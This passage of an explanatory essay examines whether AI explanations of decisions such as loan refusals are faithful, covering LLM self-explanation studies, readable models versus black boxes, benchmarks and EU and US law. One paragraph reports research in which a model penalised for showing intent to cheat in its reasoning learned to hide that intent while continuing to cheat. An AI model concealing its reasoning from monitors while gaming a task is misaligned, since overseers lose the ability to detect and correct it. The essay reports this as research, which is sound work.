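Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points and removing 11% to 37% of the errors. The second cases came from real data, so this test is more realistic than inserting random words, and it will still work when models learn to ignore hints. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% of errors removed for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident.

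These gains don't yet show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because an explanation might help just by spelling out factors that any reasonable model would use. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of errors removed, averaged over the top three models in each family.

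| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence against the view that a model has no access at all to the reasons for its answers. Some models could have taken those reasons from their written reasoning, but this would not explain the result for the Gemma 3 models, whose own explanations also did better even though they do not reason in writing before they answer.

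The table also shows that the advantage is small. Explanations from another model, which had only the case and the answer, gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another capable model could have written most of what helped the observers. Such an explanation may still be correct, because two models that give the same answer often have similar grounds for it. But a lender could not take a useful self-explanation as proof that the model had examined its own reasoning.

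In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the self-explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

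The researchers think these failures occur mostly because models struggle to put into words how they use the features that matter most to a task. Hidden bias does not seem to cause most of them. When models predicted people's income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in sex or race. Random variation in answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, observers who read its explanations removed 36% of the errors, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would remove 78%.

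All of these observers were language models, and people may gain much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to general-knowledge questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
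| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth describe this as a measurable gain, but two points on 700 questions could easily be chance. The rise in confidence, however, is large. Strong language models in the same role gained about 15 points, and weak ones gained about 30. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, which makes them poor stand-ins for people.

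The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches to eligible students, and a participant inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Explanations misled participants when a convincing detail had no bearing on the next answer.

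### Training models to disclose what influenced them

If models can report some of their reasons, training might get them to report more. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wants the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy because it changed the answer, and should leave it out if it had made no difference.

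During training, the model earns a point if its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed its answer, or leaves out one that did not. The researchers balanced the examples so that half of the inserted words changed the answer, which prevents a model from succeeding by always mentioning the inserted word or never mentioning it. Over the whole dataset, they then measured the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, a score called Phi-CCT.

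With random words, the score rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If the models mentioned the word in half of their explanations, these scores would mean that whether the word influenced the answer matched whether the explanation mentioned it in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With hints such as a teacher's opinion, the paper reports scores of 0.66 and 0.61, but it gives the same two figures for models trained in a different way, so one pair may be a copying error.

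That other training taught the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for random words. Yet their explanations still tended to be generic, such as that the word did not affect the decision. So a model can have information about an influence and still leave it out of its explanation. It is less clear that this information came from introspection, because a model could also learn which kinds of words usually change answers, as an outside observer might.

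The gains depend on the metric. The researchers labelled which words mattered before training and did not measure how much training changed the models' decisions, so part of the improvement may come from decisions shifting to fit the old labels. The program that looks for mentions recognises only forms of the inserted word, so it misses paraphrases. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they detected no influence, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives the reader less information.

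Disclosure carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all to another kind of influence. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, but Qwen showed no such effect, and training on hints did not carry over to random words. The influences in a loan application are ordinary facts such as income and loan length, and the study did not test whether the models would disclose those more faithfully.

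*FaithLM* (2026) revises the explanation without changing the model. It scores an explanation by giving the model a hint that contradicts the explanation and checking whether the answer shifts, then repeatedly revises the prompt and the explanation to raise that score. The score rose consistently on three datasets. However, as with the loop that corrected narratives, the same score both guides the revisions and measures their success, so an independent test would be more convincing.

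Training can also teach a model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on a task. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so its behaviour would have seemed better to anyone monitoring only the text. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on models' written reasoning.

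Models disclosed more when Cheah and colleagues rewarded disclosure, and less when Baker and colleagues penalized it. A lender that trained a model on applicants' complaints might also teach it to hide its reasons, because applicants would complain most about explanations that admitted an awkward reason.

### Writing text from internal activity

Instead of relying on a model's own account, researchers can examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) train language models to answer questions about this activity in words. Mayne and colleagues list this among several recent studies in which further training helped models report internal information more accurately, and suggest that the improvement may carry over to explanations.

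This approach answers part of Parcalabescu and Frank's objection because it starts from the model's internal activity. But a language model is again turning numbers into prose, as it did with the SHAP table, and it may again write a sensible story that doesn't match the numbers. The text is also harder to check, because code can look up each feature's sign and rank in a SHAP table, but internal activity has no such labels. Researchers can partly check it by planting hints. If a hint changes the answer and the model's own explanation leaves it out, they can see whether the description of the internal activity mentions it.

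## Should a readable model replace the black box?

A lender could replace the black box with a readable model, such as a short rule list or an additive model, whose structure serves as the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument for doing so whenever a decision can seriously harm someone.

Rudin argues that an explanation matching the black box on every possible case would itself be a complete model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and readers cannot tell which. Rudin adds that a readable model is often about as accurate when the data have meaningful features, such as age or past debts. If so, the black box has no advantage to justify the risk of misleading people.

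### Does an incomplete explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". This is true of what Rudin calls an explanation, which is a second, simpler model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If the simpler model agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the black box on the other 10%.

An explanation can also describe a single case, and then it can be true while covering very little. "With an 18-month loan, the forest would have given you a risk of 22%" is either true or false, and the lender can check by running the forest. It could not replace the forest, because it contains nothing about other applicants. An exact SHAP value is likewise true when described as an average, but not when described as "the most important reason". Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

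Matching a black box's outputs is not enough to explain them either, as Rudin shows with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race itself, only features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. A simple model that reproduced every score could replace COMPAS in future, but it might still give the wrong reasons for past scores.

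Developers cannot count on finding a better explanation by searching harder. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, no practical algorithm can be expected to find explanations that are both interpretable and exactly faithful.

### When a partial explanation helps

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. It points out that human experts' stated reasons often differ from the process that produced their judgements, and that people rely on those experts anyway. It also cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. In a study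 by Wang and Yin, which the paper also cites, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

Rudin correctly objects that highlighting an image shows which part a network uses but not how the network uses it. A radiologist can still look at the highlighted spot and judge whether it is a lesion, so the explanation only has to direct attention to evidence that the reader can assess independently. A loan applicant who reads that a low balance counted against them can't make a comparable check, because the reason exists only inside the lender's predictor.

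Oh defends post-hoc methods in science on similar grounds. A researcher may use a predictor to learn about a disease, and an explanation that describes the predictor imperfectly can still suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment. A refused applicant, however, is asking about the predictor itself, and no later experiment will correct any mistakes in the letter.

### Rule lists and risk scores

Rudin's main example of a readable replacement is this list, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

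1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching for the rules that minimise

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training cases}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

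With λ = 0.01, for example, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. This kind of search can take too long to be practical, but CORELS finished in under a minute on these data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false predictions there. The list has only three rules, so anyone can check its inputs for mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>).

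The comparison is a strong argument against secrecy but a weaker one against complexity. Rudin notes that COMPAS did not come from a standard machine-learning algorithm and would probably be readable if its owner published it. The list's success therefore does not show that readable models can match a modern black box. Rudin also cites studies in which readable machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as accurately as standard ones, but rearrest may be hard for any method to predict.

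In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read their models, they found errors in the data and built better features, a benefit that a benchmark on fixed data doesn't measure. These changes improved the predictions more than switching algorithms would have.

### One set of figures, two conclusions

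Selbæk and Hammer quantified the choice between a readable model and an explained black box using AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had risk scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and two who repaid had 0.5 and 0.2. The defaulter has the higher score in three of the four pairs that match a defaulter with a repayer, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect ranking.

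The table shows average AUC on the researchers' classification datasets. They trained the additive model, which adds up one fitted curve per feature, directly on the outcomes. They built the SHAP predictor only from a black box's SHAP values.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

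Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. The black boxes are the most accurate, and the SHAP curves convey almost as much about the outcome as the additive model does. A lender could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would show. They add that the figures don't settle the debate, which also concerns auditing and people's ability to contest decisions.

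A defender of readable models can draw the opposite conclusion. The researchers attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage in accuracy to interactions between features, which the SHAP curves cannot show. An additive model is slightly less accurate, but its curves show its whole calculation.

The AUC of 0.895 measures how well the rebuilt predictor ranks outcomes, not how closely it follows the black box on each case. Two predictors can have nearly the same AUC and disagree about many individuals. The rebuilt predictor's earlier R² of 0.798 against the black boxes' outputs was good but far from a full match. A refused applicant needs to know why the black box refused their application, and an explanation can fail to show that even when the rebuilt predictor ranks borrowers well.

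How much the gap of 0.017 matters depends on the use. The additive model ranks 100 of every 1,000 pairs wrongly, about a fifth more than the 83 that the black boxes get wrong. A large lender would notice the extra errors in its losses. A readable model could close some of the gap by including a few interactions.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) does include them. It calculates

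$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

where each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve for one feature and each *f<sub>jk</sub>* is a grid for one chosen pair. Log-odds are another way of expressing a probability, on a scale where effects can be added. A person can plot every term.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares an EBM with nine other methods on 442,067 answers to a US health survey. The task was to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. The study also includes TabICL, a tabular foundation model. This type of model is a neural network pre-trained on many tables, and it makes predictions for a new table without further training.

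| Method | AUC with all 39 features | AUC without two suspect features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The suspect features were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may be consequences of the heart attack rather than warnings of it. Removing them lowered every method's performance by about 0.05. The best and worst of the ten methods then differed by only 0.0045, so the choice of features mattered about ten times as much as the choice of method. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

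This is one dataset, and broader benchmarks are less favourable to the EBM. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a chess-style rating based on which method does better on each dataset. When several versions of each model were tuned and combined, the EBM was rated 1292 and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, was rated 1532. On the usual Elo scale, that means LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. But Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one. On average, the best method's error on a dataset was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's, which implies that the EBM's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's. With default settings the two had almost the same rating, 1202 and 1206, so most of LightGBM's lead came from tuning and combining.

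The best black boxes have improved since then. The November 2026 leaderboards in *TabAbax* (2026) cover 51 datasets from the same benchmark. The foundation model Kumo-Tabular leads with a rating of 1957. Tuned and combined LightGBM has 1411, so Kumo-Tabular would be expected to beat it about 96% of the time. Rudin compared readable models with the boosted trees, random forests and neural networks of 2018, and the claim that readable models are often as accurate is harder to defend against newer systems.

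The same paper suggests that a random forest, the black box in the loan example, is a poor compromise. On a second benchmark with 98 classification datasets, tuned and combined random forests are rated 962 and linear models 949, a difference well within the margin of error. On the 44 datasets where the task is to predict a number, the forests do clearly better. A lender would need to fit a readable model to its own loan applications to find out whether a forest is worth using.

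Small trees and rule lists have less evidence behind them than additive models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, in which decision trees and rule lists were less accurate than combined models, but only by a limited amount. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. For classification, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best. So a poor result from one readable model does not show that a lender needs a black box.

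The gap between readable models and black boxes is largest for images and text. The meaning of a pixel or word depends on what surrounds it, so a separate curve for each input is nearly useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can still build some readability into these models.

Simple additive models also fail when features interact strongly, but such interactions don't always require a black box. An additive model without pairwise terms cannot learn the earlier matching model at all. The rule "if *x*₁ equals *x*₂, output 1; otherwise output 0" reproduces it perfectly and is easier to read than any set of curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out more generally that a dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and developers can search among them for a readable one.

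Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The benchmarks support the weaker rule better, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models varies so much between datasets that someone has to measure it each time.

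### What the law requires after a refusal

Rudin complained in 2018 that European data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The law has since become clearer, though it still doesn't require a readable model.

Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions about jobs as well as credit, because the Act classes both uses as high-risk. The organisation that uses the system has to explain the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the original date should check the amended text.

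The article contains no measure of faithfulness. But a letter that presents a favourable feature as a reason for refusal misstates a main element of the decision, so it seems very unlikely to comply. It is less clear whether a letter complies if it names the right features but omits how the predictor combined them.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A readable and plausible explanation would fail that test if it were false.

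Handing over a complex formula would also fail, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough. A lender can do this by rerunning a black box with changed data, without SHAP or a readable model. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not be the easiest one for that person to make. The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

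US law is the most specific of the three, but only for credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A statement that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Employers have no general federal duty to explain why they turned someone down.

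Under that commentary, a lender must also disclose the real reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A narrator that replaces an odd reason with a sensible one breaks this rule. The lender does not need to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of loan" is an acceptable reason. US law therefore does not require the speculation about a "limited financial cushion", which distinguishes a narrative from a list.

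A correct SHAP table does not determine the principal reasons for a refusal either. The commentary allows more than one way of choosing them, including comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, just as changing the baseline changes SHAP values.

### A narrative written from a readable model

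A lender that wants a friendly letter can still use a narrator with a readable model. As an invented example, suppose a scorecard adds up points for risk and refuses anyone with 3 or more:

| Applicant's record | Scorecard rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 48-month loan | over 36 months | +3 |
| 150 DM in checking account | under 200 DM | +2 |
| No missed payments | clean record | −1 |
| Total | refuse at 3 or more | 4 |

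The narrator receives this table instead of SHAP values. The extraction test can then compare the letter with the actual calculation, so a letter faithful to the table is also faithful to the predictor. Code can also check advice. A 36-month loan would reduce the total to 1, and raising the balance above 200 DM would reduce it to 2. Either change would reverse the decision. Advice to borrow less would be wrong because the scorecard does not use the loan amount.

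Bin Tareaf and colleagues show why the numbers should come from the model itself. They applied KernelSHAP and LIME to their EBM and compared the resulting feature rankings with the EBM's own using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of features the same way and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, so it needed a lot of computation to approximate a ranking the researchers could read directly from the EBM. LIME stayed near 0.63, and its top ten features included only about six of the EBM's top ten.

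Readability also let them correct the model directly. With one cut-off for everyone, the EBM missed a much larger share of heart attacks among women than among men, and the detection rates differed by 12.8 percentage points on average. Deleting the terms that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each group reduced it to 1 point. Ordinary methods that also work on black boxes reduced the gap about as well, but the benefit of editing the EBM was that an auditor could see every change.

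A narrator can still reverse a sign when it describes a scorecard, or invent a reason why long loans are risky. For a three-line scorecard, the prose may add little to the points. A visible calculation also doesn't guarantee that people will read it carefully. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw clear feature weights were worse at noticing a faulty model than people who saw only a black box.

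### Explaining a decision by similar cases

Karolczak and Stefanowski would rather show people a prototype, a typical past case that resembles theirs. They argue that people naturally sort things by comparing them with familiar examples, as doctors do when they recognise a disease from its typical signs. They also cite a user study in which people preferred examples to feature scores for images, text and audio. They propose a research direction and do not test prototypes on loan applicants.

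A lender might explain a refusal by showing the applicant a past borrower who had a similar loan length and balance and defaulted. If a random forest made the decision, this is another post-hoc explanation. The forest did not reach its decision by comparing the applicant with that borrower, and the two may be similar on features the forest hardly used.

The explanation is much stronger when the predictor really works by comparison. In kernel regression, the prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

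$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

*K* measures how similar the applicant *x* is to past borrower *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that borrower defaulted and 0 if not. If three borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two defaulted, the predicted risk is 80%. The lender can show exactly which cases produced that figure. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) aims to make foundation models' predictions depend explicitly on their training examples in this way, which could keep some of the models' accuracy while showing the basis for each prediction. But if a neural network calculates the similarities, the applicant still won't know why those borrowers counted as similar.

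Whole cases are also hard to compare when they have dozens of features. Karolczak and Stefanowski favour prototypes with only a few related features, such as a long loan and a low balance, but acknowledge that nobody has yet made these work well for tabular data. Privacy is another open problem, because a lender can't simply send one customer another customer's finances.

However, a search for similar cases could show that an application is far from every past case and that the prediction is therefore a guess, which feature scores tend to hide. In the household energy experiment, accurate SHAP narratives made false meter readings look reasonable. A search for similar winter weeks would probably have found none with such low consumption, which would have been a reason to distrust the forecast.
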